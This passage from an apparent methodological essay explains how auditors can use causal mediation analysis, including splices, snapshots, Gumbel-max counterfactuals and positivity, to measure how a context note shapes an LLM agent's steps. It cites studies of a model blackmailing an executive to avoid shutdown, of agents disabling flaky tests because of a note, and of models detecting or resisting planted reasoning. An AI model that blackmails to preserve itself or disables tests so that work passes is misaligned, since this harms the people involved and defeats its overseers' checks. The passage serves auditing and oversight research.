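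In an invented example, a purchasing agent handles a product that the warehouse has in stock with probability 0.5. Without special instructions, the agent queries the live stock system, which is always accurate, and then leaves a draft order for someone to approve. The context item is a note telling the agent to check the catalogue instead and to submit orders without approval. The catalogue is out of date and lists the product as in stock half the time, regardless of what the warehouse holds.

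When the agent submits an order, it uses the warehouse if the report lists the product as in stock and an outside supplier if not. The warehouse can't fill an order for a product it lacks, and the company's system refuses outside orders for products the warehouse already has. An order therefore succeeds only if the report matches the stock. Let Y = 1 if an order goes through during the run.

Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome when the agent has the note's permission to submit orders but gets the report it would have obtained without the note. That report is always true, so the order always succeeds and the average outcome is 1. If an experimenter instead saves the report from a run without the note and splices it into a run with the note on another day, the stock may have changed. The old report matches the new stock half the time, so the average outcome is 0.5.

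| | True value | Splice into a fresh environment |
|---|---|---|
| E[Y(0)] | 0 | 0 |
| E[Y(1, M(0))] | 1 | 0.5 |
| E[Y(1)] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Natural direct effect | 1 | 0.5 |
| Natural indirect effect | −0.5 | 0 |

Sending the agent to the catalogue loses half the orders, and the company could recover them by keeping the permission and dropping the instruction about the catalogue. An auditor who trusted the splice would wrongly conclude that the note has no influence through the agent's steps.

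The stock plays the same role as the genetic marker in the knee surgery example. It affects M(0) and Y(1, m) but not M(1) or Y(0, m), which makes it what Andrews and Didelez call a "cross-world confounder". The control described earlier would not detect it. Records from note-free runs lead to no completed orders when spliced into note-free runs, and records from runs with the note lead to success half the time when spliced into runs with the note. Uninterrupted runs give the same results. The mediation formula also gives 0.5, since an order based on either report succeeds half the time when the stock varies freely.

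### Restoring a snapshot

In a software environment, unlike with patients, an experimenter can solve this problem by saving a snapshot of the environment's entire state and restoring it later. In the stock example, the experimenter pauses the note-free run just before the agent acts and saves a snapshot of the warehouse system. The run then finishes, which gives Y(0). Next, the experimenter restores the snapshot, adds the note to the context and lets the agent act again. The report now matches the stock in the warehouse when the agent places the order, so the order succeeds every time. Repeating this for many note-free runs gives the correct average of 1.

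The snapshot should come from the end of the note-free steps, because those steps may have changed the environment. If the coding agent's record describes an edit to a file, restoring the project to its initial state would erase that edit, and the record would no longer match the file when the agent continues. The experimenter has to add the note to the project file as well as the context, or the agent could reopen the file and find the note missing.

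The snapshot has to preserve whatever could have influenced the steps and could still influence the outcome, such as stock levels, file contents and background processes. A random network delay after the splice doesn't have to repeat exactly if it is independent of the earlier steps.

Saved tool results are a substitute that requires fewer resources but covers less. Zhang and colleagues reuse recorded results in their replays, which is enough to see what the agent would propose next. But a recorded result can't show whether an order would succeed, and there is none to return if the agent makes a new call.

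Nobody outside the company that runs a live website can restore it to an earlier state. Prices change, other customers buy things, and the agent may have bought the last unit during the note-free run. Splicing soon after the original run helps. If the stock had been redrawn in only 10% of cases by the time of the splice, the estimate would be 0.95 instead of 0.5. But the experimenter would need to know how quickly the website changes, which the agent's code doesn't show.

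Another possibility is to infer the state of the environment and simulate the rest. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, did this for an agent that configures a mobile phone network, to estimate what would have happened in a particular episode if the user had given a different instruction. The language model's noise is known because the software generates it, but the network's conditions are hidden. So they trained a second model to estimate those conditions from what the network had reported, and passed the estimates to a simulator.

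Across 100 test episodes, this method predicted the network's data rate with an average error of 0.15. Running the real system again under the new instruction gave an error of 0.28, and running the simulator with randomly drawn conditions gave 0.33. The new run used the right system but under different conditions, as with the old stock report. These differences cancel over many runs when estimating an average total effect, but they can matter for Y(1, M(0)), because the steps and the outcome have to belong to the same environment.

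The test conditions were favourable because the "real" network was itself a simulation, and Farzaneh and colleagues built their simulator with the same software and layout, simplifying the signal and traffic models. An experimenter working with an online shop would have to model its stock, prices and customers from the outside, and the estimated natural effects would depend on that model as well as on the agent.

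## When only some of the agent's steps are the mediator

When the mediator is the complete record of steps, the sampler's design guarantees cross-world independence. Auditors often ask about only some of the steps. For example, they may want to know how much of a note's influence ran through the agent's tool calls, because a monitor can block those. The steps they leave out, such as an early plan, can still affect both the tool calls and the final action, so knowing how the software draws tokens is no longer enough to establish cross-world independence.

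### The recanting witness

Suppose an agent writes a plan, makes a tool call and then acts, and the auditor chooses the tool call as the mediator. A note in the context can influence the action by four routes.

| Route | Part of which effect |
|---|---|
| Note → action | Direct |
| Note → plan → action | Direct |
| Note → tool call → action | Indirect |
| Note → plan → tool call → action | Indirect |

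The plan is on both a direct and an indirect route, which makes it a recanting witness. To separate the two effects, an analyst has to use, for one route, the value the plan would have with the note and, for the other, the value it would have without the note. Steen and Vansteelandt compare this to a witness who makes a statement and then has to retract it.

Their example is a trial that offered job-search workshops to 1,249 unemployed people and gave 552 others a booklet. The workshops might improve mental health by helping people find work. They might also raise people's confidence, which could make them more likely to find work and less depressed even if they don't find any. If finding work is the mediator, confidence is a recanting witness.

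Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, if the diagram has no hidden variables and the error terms are independent, data can determine the effect along a chosen set of routes if and only if there is no recanting witness for that set. When there is none, the edge g-formula gives the effect. Like the mediation formula, it multiplies the probabilities of the variables in order, but it lets the analyst set the item to present or absent separately for each arrow that leaves the item.

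Recanting witnesses are hard to avoid in agents, because a plan usually stays in the context and the model can read it both when it makes the tool call and when it acts. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a web agent that chooses from a list of available actions. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the list changed the agent's decision only if the list was its sole source for the value it needed. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the value earlier and recovered it from its record of past actions.

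### Why randomising every step does not help

Write L for the plan. If the error terms are independent, the average needed for the natural effects is

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ<sub>l, l′, m</sub> E[Y | A = 1, L = l, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0, L = l′) × P(L(1) = l, L(0) = l′)

An experimenter who can set the note, the plan and the tool call in any combination can measure the first two factors. The third is the probability that the same run would write plan l with the note and plan l′ without it, which can't be observed because no run happens both with and without the note. Assuming independent errors doesn't determine this probability, because that assumption only makes the noise in the plan independent of the noise in the tool call, and L(1) and L(0) both depend on the noise in the plan. When the mediator is the complete record, it includes the plan, so only one version of the plan matters.

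An invented example shows how much the missing factor can matter. A coding agent has to choose between two libraries, numbered 0 and 1. It writes a plan naming one (L), then makes a tool call that installs that library (M). If the installed library matches the plan, the agent submits its work (Y = 1). Otherwise it stops to ask the user (Y = 0). The context item is a note about the project. The agent plans to use each library in half of its runs, whether or not it sees the note.

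If nobody intervenes, the agent always submits, so the total effect of the note is zero. The note also has no effect in two other experiments. If the experimenter makes every tool call install library 1, the agent submits in half the runs under both conditions. If the experimenter sets both the plan and the tool call, the agent submits whenever the two match, under both conditions.

In Y(1, M(0)), the agent has the plan it would write with the note and the tool call it would make without the note. It therefore submits only if it would have chosen the same library in both cases.

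| Library choices with and without the note, in the same run | E[Y(1, M(0))] | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always opposite | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A coupling is a rule for matching runs with the item to runs without it, and each row of the table assumes a different one. In the first row, the note changes nothing in any run. In the last row, it changes the library in every run, but as many runs switch from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0, so the averages stay the same, and no experiment can tell these cases apart.

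Two standard calculations give different answers here, and neither reveals the coupling. Every logged run ends with a submission, so applying the mediation formula to the logs gives E[Y(1, M(0))] = 1 and direct and indirect effects of zero. Splicing a tool call from a run without the note into a separate run with the note gives 0.5 instead, because the second run has its own plan, which matches the spliced call only half the time. An auditor could report either result without noticing that it depends on an assumption about how runs correspond.

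The data constrain the direct and indirect effects more tightly if the note changes how often the agent chooses each library. Suppose the agent plans to use library 1 in 80% of runs with the note and 20% without it. It still always submits if nobody interferes, so the total effect is still zero. At most 20% of runs would choose library 1 under both conditions, and at most 20% would choose library 0 under both. The choices therefore agree in at most 40% of runs, and they may never agree. This puts the natural direct effect between −1 and −0.6, and the natural indirect effect between 0.6 and 1. Splicing gives a direct effect of −0.68, which is within the range, but the mediation formula applied to the logs still gives an impossible value of zero.

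The auditor can avoid the problem by treating the plan and the tool call as a joint mediator. Both then come from the same condition and always match, so the direct and indirect effects are zero under every coupling. But this measures the influence through the plan and the tool call together, not how much passed through the tool call.

Steen and Vansteelandt describe another solution for some diagrams. If the note affected the tool call only through the plan, and the plan affected the action only through the tool call, the plan could replace the tool call as the mediator. This solution doesn't work here because the agent compares the plan with the installed library just before it acts.

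### Replaying the random numbers

Because the agent is software, a researcher can run it twice with each random seed, once with the note and once without. This seems to solve these problems, because the researcher can then count how often the paired plans agree.

The same seed isn't always enough. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the two inputs may differ in length, so the same random numbers may not be used at the same positions in the text. They therefore save the state of the random number generator at every token and restore it when they regenerate the text. They also have to specify how random numbers determine a token, and for this they use Gumbel-max sampling:

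1. The software takes the logarithm of each possible token's probability.
2. For each token, it draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a longer tail on the right.
3. It adds the two numbers and chooses the token with the highest total.

Over many draws, each token is picked in proportion to its probability. To find what the model would have written in a different context, the software computes the new probabilities, adds the original random numbers and again picks the token with the highest total. It repeats this for each later token.

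In the following invented example, an agent has three possible next steps, each represented by one token.

| Next step | Random number | Probability without the note | Total without the note | Probability with the note | Total with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | 0.40 | 0.2 | −1.21 | 0.6 | −0.11 |
| Read the code | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| Ask the user | −0.30 | 0.3 | −1.50 | 0.1 | −2.60 |

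Without the note, the agent reads the code. With the note and the same random numbers, it reruns the test.

Gumbel-max sampling is counterfactually stable, which means the choice can switch from one token to another only if the new context raises the second token's probability relative to the first's. In the table, the agent could not have switched from reading the code to asking the user, because the note reduces the probability of asking by a larger factor than the probability of reading.

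Chatzi and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a story written by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, in which Captain Lyra finds treasure but loses her crew and family. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when they drew new random numbers. When they reused the saved ones, it stayed the same for more than a sentence, then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love. In a larger test, they replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, and reusing the random numbers again kept the new text closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

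An auditor who has only a log doesn't have the random numbers used to sample it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw random numbers that could have produced an existing text. At each position, the method draws a total for the chosen token, then lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting each token's log probability from its total gives its random number. The method requires the model's probabilities. Many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text, so one log can have many counterfactual versions.

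They used the method to study GPT2-XL, an older model, after an edit meant to make it place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris and generated the edited model's versions of them. The museum was in Rome in 54.6% of these versions and still in Paris in the rest. Other details often changed too, such as who founded the museum. The phone-network study by Farzaneh and colleagues (2026) applies the same kind of counterfactual to an agent.

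### Equivalent samplers that pair runs differently

Gumbel-max is one way to turn probabilities into tokens. Another is inverse transform sampling, which lists the tokens in a fixed order and gives each a section of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals its probability. It then draws one random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the token whose section contains it. In any given context, each token has the same probability under both methods, so we cannot find out which one the software uses by experimenting on the agent's behaviour. But the choice of method can affect what the agent would have done in a particular run if the context had been different.

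In the library example, suppose the first word of the plan determines the library: "Adopt" leads to library 0 and "Use" to library 1. Without the note, the agent starts with each word half the time. The table compares three ways the agent might start its plan when it has the note, again choosing each word half the time. Both samplers reuse their random numbers, and the words are in alphabetical order for inverse transform sampling.

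| First word with the note (library 0 / library 1) | Natural direct effect under inverse transform sampling | Natural direct effect under Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| "Adopt" / "Use" | 0 (always the same library) | 0 (always the same library) |
| "Choose" / "Try" | 0 (always the same library) | −0.5 (independent choices) |
| "Take" / "Install" | −1 (always opposite libraries) | −0.5 (independent choices) |

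With inverse transform sampling, a number below 0.5 selects the word that comes first alphabetically. "Adopt" and "Choose" both come first in their pairs and lead to library 0, so the choices agree. "Install" comes before "Take" but leads to library 1, so the choices are opposite. Gumbel-max draws a separate number for each word, so the numbers for "Adopt" and "Use" don't help predict a choice between two other words.

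In every row, the agent chooses each library half the time and always submits its work. Yet its natural direct effect ranges from 0 to −1, depending on the wording of the plan and the order of the vocabulary. A real model spreads its probability over many more words, so its pairings would usually be less extreme, but they would depend on the same arbitrary details.

Ravfogel and colleagues argue for Gumbel-max because it doesn't depend on the order of the vocabulary and because it follows from a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In that model, each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from a shared distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the probabilities that language models use. But we can't establish from an agent's behaviour that it chooses this way. Ravfogel and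 colleagues describe their choice as an appeal to precedent, and acknowledge that other samplers are possible, some of which also have counterfactual stability.

Chatzi and colleagues also criticize that stability, writing that it "prioritizes" the token the model originally chose. This is useful to someone who wants to change one word of a story and keep the rest, but an auditor who relies on it may underestimate how often an item changed what an agent did. In the version of the library example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, if the agent uses the same two words with and without the note, Gumbel-max gives a direct effect of −0.6, the possible value closest to zero.

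Chatzi and colleagues also report an argument by Haugh and Singal that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that stability can permit counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. When Chatzi and colleagues repeated their token-replacement test with inverse transform sampling, which lacks stability, the new text was less similar to the original. Sampling only from the most likely tokens, a common practice, can also break the guarantee of stability, but in their tests the new text still stayed relatively close to the original.

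An auditor could read the agent's code and use the coupling its sampler implies. This would show what the program would have produced from the same generator state if the note had been missing, which may be what a programmer needs to know to reproduce a bug. But the estimate of the note's direct effect would then depend on details that differ between equally correct samplers. If the provider switched to an equivalent sampler, the estimate could go from 0 to −1 even though users would see no change in the agent's behaviour. This problem doesn't arise with a complete record, because any ordinary sampler then gives the same averages.

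### When paired runs diverge

Pairing gets harder as the runs get longer. Suppose the note leads an agent to make one extra tool call. The random numbers used to sample the name of a library at token 500 in one run may now be used to sample a word in the middle of an error report in the other. Researchers could match the runs by tool call instead of by token, but they would then have to decide which calls correspond, and the agent's behaviour doesn't determine that either.

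Aghzal and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to build matched pairs of runs. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, where 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list of available actions. To understand why, they wanted pairs that differed only in whether the agent chose an available action. They removed the available action that the agent had chosen from the list and let the agent choose again. The agent then chose an unavailable action in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs were too different to compare.

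Some of this divergence was inevitable, since the agent could no longer choose the action they had removed. They also weren't testing whether shared random numbers would keep the runs from diverging. But once an agent has visited a different page, it chooses its next action in a different situation, and the partner run may have no equivalent step.

### Whether the note caused this action

The claim that the note made this agent disable this test, unlike a claim about an average effect, depends on what would have happened in this particular run without the note. Ravfogel and colleagues distinguish more generally between interventions, which produce new samples from a changed system, and counterfactuals, which concern a sample that already exists.

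A large average effect can still support a claim about one run. In the flaky-test example, the agent disables the test in 59% of runs with the note and 5.8% without it. At most 5.8% of all runs would therefore end with the test disabled whether or not the note was there. So among the runs where the agent had the note and disabled the test, the note made the difference in at least (0.59 − 0.058) / 0.59, or 90%, and possibly all of them.

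An auditor who deletes the note and reruns the log many times will find that the agent leaves the test enabled in 94.2% of the reruns. That figure is the probability that the note made the difference only if the run with the note and its counterpart without it are independent. But however the two runs are coupled, the auditor can say that the note very probably made the difference, provided the rates come from reruns of the same starting context.

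The same method can also give no information. In the first version of the library example, the agent chooses library 1 in half of its runs, whether or not it has the note. For a run in which it had the note and chose library 1, the probability that it would have chosen library 0 without the note could be anything from 0 to 1.

An auditor still needs a coupling here, even with a complete record. Suppose a log shows the note, a "flaky" entry and a disabled test. If the auditor deletes the note and keeps the agent's steps, the chance of a disabled test falls from 0.80 to 0.40. Of the runs with the note and the entry that disabled the test, between 50% and 75% would have left it enabled without the note. The exact share depends on how the random numbers behind the final action correspond with and without the note, even though the steps are the same.

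In a study of bias, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census entries that listed each person's sex, then details such as marital status and occupation, and then income. For 114 of these fictional people, they changed the sex, kept all the details between sex and income, and regenerated the income with the original random numbers. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men.

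The average change in income is a direct effect because they kept everything between sex and income the same, and any correct sampler would reproduce it. The statement about most men and most women also depends on how the sampler pairs each person's two incomes, so another sampler with identical probabilities could change a different number of incomes without changing the average.

### Path-specific effects over many steps

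When there is a recanting witness, researchers often estimate a narrower indirect effect. It includes only the routes on which the cause acts directly on the mediator. In the library example, this means the route from the note to the tool call to the action, without the route that passes through the plan first:

E[Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0)))] − E[Y(0)]

The plan appears twice in this expression, both times as the plan the agent would write without the note. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) studies this narrower effect and stresses that both appearances refer to the same value for the same individual. With an agent, the experimenter can use the same plan in both places in a single run by letting the agent write its plan without the note, adding the note while the agent makes its tool call, and removing it before the agent acts.

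In the library example, the tool call always follows the plan, so the narrower effect is zero under every coupling. Suppose instead that when the agent can see the note during the tool call, it installs the wrong library 20% of the time, whatever the plan. It would then submit its work in 80% of these mixed runs, so the effect would be −0.2, again under every coupling.

In *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019) extend the narrower effect to a mediator measured repeatedly. They use the UK's Millennium Cohort Study to estimate how much of the effect of socio-economic status on children's mental health passes through mothers' psychological distress. At each visit, distress and other circumstances may depend on everything measured before. Their indirect effect includes only routes on which socio-economic status directly affects a mother's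 distress at one of the visits. If socio-economic status first changes another circumstance, which then causes distress, they count that influence in the direct effect.

They consider this interpretation both sensible and necessary, because the effect along every route through the mediator can't be identified without what they call overly stringent assumptions. Identifying even the narrower effect requires independent errors and no unmeasured common causes of any two of the exposure, the mediator and the outcome.

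Suppose an agent reads a note, reasons that a test is flaky, and makes a series of tool calls based on that reasoning. If the tool calls are the mediator and the reasoning is an earlier variable, the narrower definition counts the note's influence through that reasoning as direct. Only what the model takes from the note itself while writing a tool call counts as indirect. An auditor would probably disagree and say that the note acted through the tool calls.

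Mittinty and Vansteelandt's estimation method weights each person by a product of ratios, one for each visit. Each ratio is the probability of the observed mediator under one exposure divided by its probability under the other, both given the person's history up to then. For an open-weight agent, a researcher can compute these probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them from data. But a product over many tool calls, each made up of many tokens, can become extremely large or small, and a few runs may then dominate the result.

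Ou, He and Nabi (2026), in *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, also allow the treatment to be repeated, with a different series of intermediate variables after each occasion. This is closer to an agent experiment in which the note can be present or absent at each decision. They show that the edge g-formula gives the average outcome for a chosen set of routes under consistency, positivity, independent errors and edge consistency. Edge consistency rules out recanting witnesses because it means that no early step has to take its with-note value on one route and its without-note value on another.

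For an agent, a researcher who knows the sampler can justify assuming independent errors if the variables together cover the complete record and the environment has no hidden influence. Ou and colleagues provide a sensitivity analysis for cases where independence is doubtful. The researcher specifies how the average outcome would vary with an intermediate variable's value in the other world, then recalculates the effect. Ou and colleagues apply their methods to the Framingham Heart Study to examine how much sustained smoking affects blood pressure through body mass index, which was measured repeatedly.

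Hidden common causes can prevent data from determining even the narrower effect. Steen and Vansteelandt describe Ilya Shpitser's extension of the recanting witness rule, which groups variables that share hidden causes into "districts". Under this rule, the data can't determine an effect that treats the note as present for one variable in a district and absent for another. In the stock example, the hidden stock level affects both the agent's report and the success of its order, so the two belong to the same district. The narrower effect treats the note as present for the report and absent for the order, so data on the note, report and order alone can't determine it. A hidden common cause of only the plan and the action doesn't cause this problem, because the narrower effect treats the note as absent for both.

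An auditor may also be unable to see the recanting witness, for example because the provider hides the agent's reasoning. Wu and colleagues show that two substitute measurements, called proxies, can make up for this. The first proxy must be independent of the mediator and the outcome, given the hidden witness and the treatment. The second must be independent of the treatment, the mediator and the first proxy, given the hidden witness.

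Summaries that the agent never reads can serve as proxies for its hidden reasoning only if each one varies enough to capture the hidden variable. If the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden variable. Two short summaries might be enough if later steps depend only on which of two libraries the reasoning favours, but they can't stand in for several pages of reasoning if later steps depend on its details.

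## Steps placed in a context that did not produce them

Splices may be hard to interpret even if the auditor avoids a recanting witness by treating the agent's complete record as the mediator, and uses an open-weight model to see all of that record. Suppose the coding agent writes, "The note in this file says the test is flaky, so I'll rerun it." If the auditor splices this sentence into a run whose file has no note, the agent's record will mention a note that isn't there. The model will still choose an action, so Y(0, m) has a value. But that value reflects how the model behaves when its record contradicts the file it has just read, which may be unlike anything it does in an ordinary run.

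The sentence also repeats the note's message, so it gives the model most of the note's information. This influence is indirect by definition, although an auditor might not regard a quotation as the agent's own work.

### Positivity for text

Positivity requires that the spliced steps could have arisen in the context they are placed in. For Y(1, M(0)), every record that can occur without the note must also be possible with it. For Y(0, M(1)), the reverse must hold. Both conditions hold in the invented example when M registers only whether the agent wrote "flaky", because both values of M occur with and without the note.

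They are harder to meet when M is the full text. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it could in principle write any record in any context, but the probability can be too small to matter, and many systems make it exactly zero. Macar and colleagues, for example, used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A record becomes impossible if one of its tokens falls outside that set in the new context. If each token in a 1,000-token record had a 0.1% chance of falling outside it, 63% of records would be impossible.

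The extreme case is a temperature of zero, where each context produces only one record, apart from numerical variation. Positivity then fails whenever the item changes the steps at all.

The problem caused by a lack of positivity depends on the method. An auditor who applies the mediation formula to logs has nothing to average if no runs with the note contain the same record as a run without it. Splicing always produces a number because the experimenter creates the missing combination, but that number may describe a situation the agent would never reach by itself.

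Other causal studies that use text also face this problem. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes an "observational-level positivity violation", in which the true process allows overlap but the text contains so much irrelevant detail that the treated and untreated groups hardly overlap in the data. A thousand agent logs with the note and a thousand without it would probably not share a single complete record, even if the note had no effect. Describing the steps in less detail can solve this.

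More data can't help if the text reveals the treatment. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) points out that if the treatment is a feature of a text, controlling for the whole text fixes the treatment, so its probability given the text is always 0 or 1. Similarly, if the agent's steps quote the note, anyone reading them knows that the note was in that run's context.

### One splice is usually less strange than the other

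Steps written without the note will often look normal in a context that contains it, because agents read many things that they never mention again. Steps written with the note may refer to it, which would look odd in a context where the note is missing. An auditor may therefore be able to measure E[Y(1, M(0))], which gives the pure direct and total indirect effects, but not E[Y(0, M(1))], which gives the total direct and pure indirect effects.

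This asymmetry depends on the item. If the item is a user's instruction to ask before editing any tests, and the spliced steps keep editing them without asking, the agent appears to have disobeyed the user. If the agent notices this, it might apologise or undo its work, and the splice would measure its response to its own apparent disobedience.

For hosted models, the splice that is easier to perform can also be harder to interpret. The splice for E[Y(0, M(1))] may still be possible with OpenAI's newest models, but its steps are more likely to refer to a note that is missing from the context.

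### Transplanted reasoning

Macar and colleagues moved reasoning from a hinted question to an unhinted one, adapting earlier mediation studies of single answers that moved a model's internal states between prompts. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model, each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer more common by at least ten percentage points. For each of these, they picked by hand one chain of reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

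Choosing chains that never mention the hint avoids the most obvious incoherence, a reference to a hint that is missing from the prompt. They attribute the gradual rise in hinted answers to "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across their full set of chains, "Wait", a word that often introduces a change of mind, was 30% less common when the model had a hint. That comparison is better evidence that the hint changed the steps, because it doesn't depend on the hand-picked chains.

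The rise is not an average natural indirect effect, because the transplanted chains were all chosen for ending in the hinted answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer to a question in 30% of runs without the hint and 50% with it, and that a complete chain always determines the answer. Transplanting randomly chosen chains from hinted runs into runs without the hint would produce the hinted answer 50% of the time, an indirect effect of 20 percentage points. Transplanting only chains that reached the hinted answer would produce it every time, an apparent effect of 70 points.

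Selecting chains that don't mention the hint also distorts the estimate, in a direction that is hard to predict. The hint may have the most influence in the runs that mention it, or the model may mention it to reject it. To estimate the average effect, researchers would have to transplant a random sample of hinted chains, including those that mention the hint and those that reach other answers. Some of these chains would refer to a professor's opinion that the new prompt doesn't contain.

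### Inserted sentences

Macar and colleagues also tested how much it matters whether an edit fits its context. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it after the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts are off-policy. To make an on-policy edit, they had the model generate many candidates for the next sentence and kept those that expressed the intended meaning.

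In the blackmail scenario, the model acts as an email agent that is about to be shut down and finds compromising information about the executive responsible. A similar scenario involves whistleblowing. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model from exposing anyone, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, at five influential points in each chain. They checked whether the surrounding text showed a change of plan, an acknowledgement of the new sentence, or no effect.

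| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones. In the blackmail scenario, though, resampled sentences changed the plan only slightly more often, and most of the difference was in how often the model acknowledged them. The final outcomes differed more. Off-policy edits usually had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while resampled sentences reduced them by up to 100%.

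Sentences from the same model's other runs worked no better than handwritten ones in either scenario, so it isn't enough for the model to have written the text; the text also has to suit the context. The experiment doesn't show why the fit matters. A resampled sentence can mention the people and facts the model has just been considering, so it may be more persuasive simply because it is more specific.

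These results are a reason to be cautious about splicing, but they don't show how large the problem is. A stray sentence interrupts a chain of reasoning, whereas in a spliced record each step still follows from the one before and only the item has changed. A record that never refers to the item may fit its new context well.

### Whether models treat supplied steps as their own

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell that someone else has supplied or altered their earlier output. They measured detection (whether a model, when asked, says the text isn't its own) separately from resistance (whether it returns to its usual answer). They used simple preference questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered consistently across seven rephrasings. Then they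 inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for one of the options.

When inserted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9–35% of cases, depending on where the text was placed, and it never disowned unaltered text. With the prompt that best elicited detection, it identified 95% of altered reasoning. Opus 4.5 often resisted inserted text without detecting it. In the test closest to splicing an agent's steps, the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply, and in 28% of trials Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer without calling the reply foreign.

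Having another model rephrase the reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

Resistance matters more for a splice because it changes the action, but it can be hard to interpret. Suppose the auditor removes the note but keeps the agent's "flaky" entry, and the agent then decides not to disable the test. If the agent reconsidered because it could no longer see any support for the entry, its decision is a legitimate part of Y(0, M(1)). If it recognised the entry as planted, the auditor has measured its response to tampering. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell recognition from a model's ordinary tendencies by behaviour alone.

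Tests on agent transcripts gave mixed results. Opus 4.5 classified as not its own 88% of supplied transcripts that contained seriously misaligned actions, but there were no genuine transcripts of this kind for comparison. Opus 4.5 was fairly good at identifying its own work on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, but close to chance on chat logs. Claude Opus 4.6 classified most of its successful SWE-bench runs as not its own. Some models were more likely to classify a run as their own if it had succeeded, and hidden formatting tags left by the testing software affected the results.

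When the researchers asked models only to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never commented on the change. So if an agent doesn't comment on a splice, an auditor still can't assume that the splice has worked.

A model can also react to a mismatch without reporting it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. In one experiment, they placed the opening words of a model's answer to "Describe haggis" after a prompt asking it to think of any food. For all eight topics they tested, entropy was higher when the opening words followed the general prompt than when they followed the original one. A version of the model without the training that turns it into an assistant showed the opposite pattern.

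G. and Lindsey explain this as a conflict with a topic the model had settled on before it began to answer. When they replaced the model's stored representation of the general prompt with that of the matching specific prompt, in four of five subjects the model stopped reporting that someone had supplied the opening, and in the fifth it became much less likely to. The experiments used older models and short prompts, and did not test agents, whose contexts mix their own words with large amounts of text from tools.

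#### Inherited errors

Models often continue in the manner of the record they are given, including its mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the simple task of keeping a running total over many turns. On each turn, the model looked up a word's number in a list and added it to the total. The researchers replaced the model's previous answers with a history in which they controlled the proportion of errors. They scored each new answer on whether the model had updated the preceding total correctly, so an inherited wrong total didn't count against it.

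The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse as the researchers added errors. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, which may be why. The task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a written counter going when they only had to add one each time.

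Histories with very high error rates also show why positivity matters. If a model makes independent mistakes on 10% of turns, the chance of 99 wrong answers in a row is 1 in 10<sup>99</sup>. Behaviour after such a history may reveal something about how the model works, but it has a negligible effect on an average over the histories the model would produce itself.

#### Records that disagree with the environment

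Spliced steps can also conflict with the files or databases they describe. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it changed a database. They then either kept the message confirming the change or replaced it with one reporting failure, and separately set the database to its state before or after the change. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, taken together, then completed the task.

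| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |

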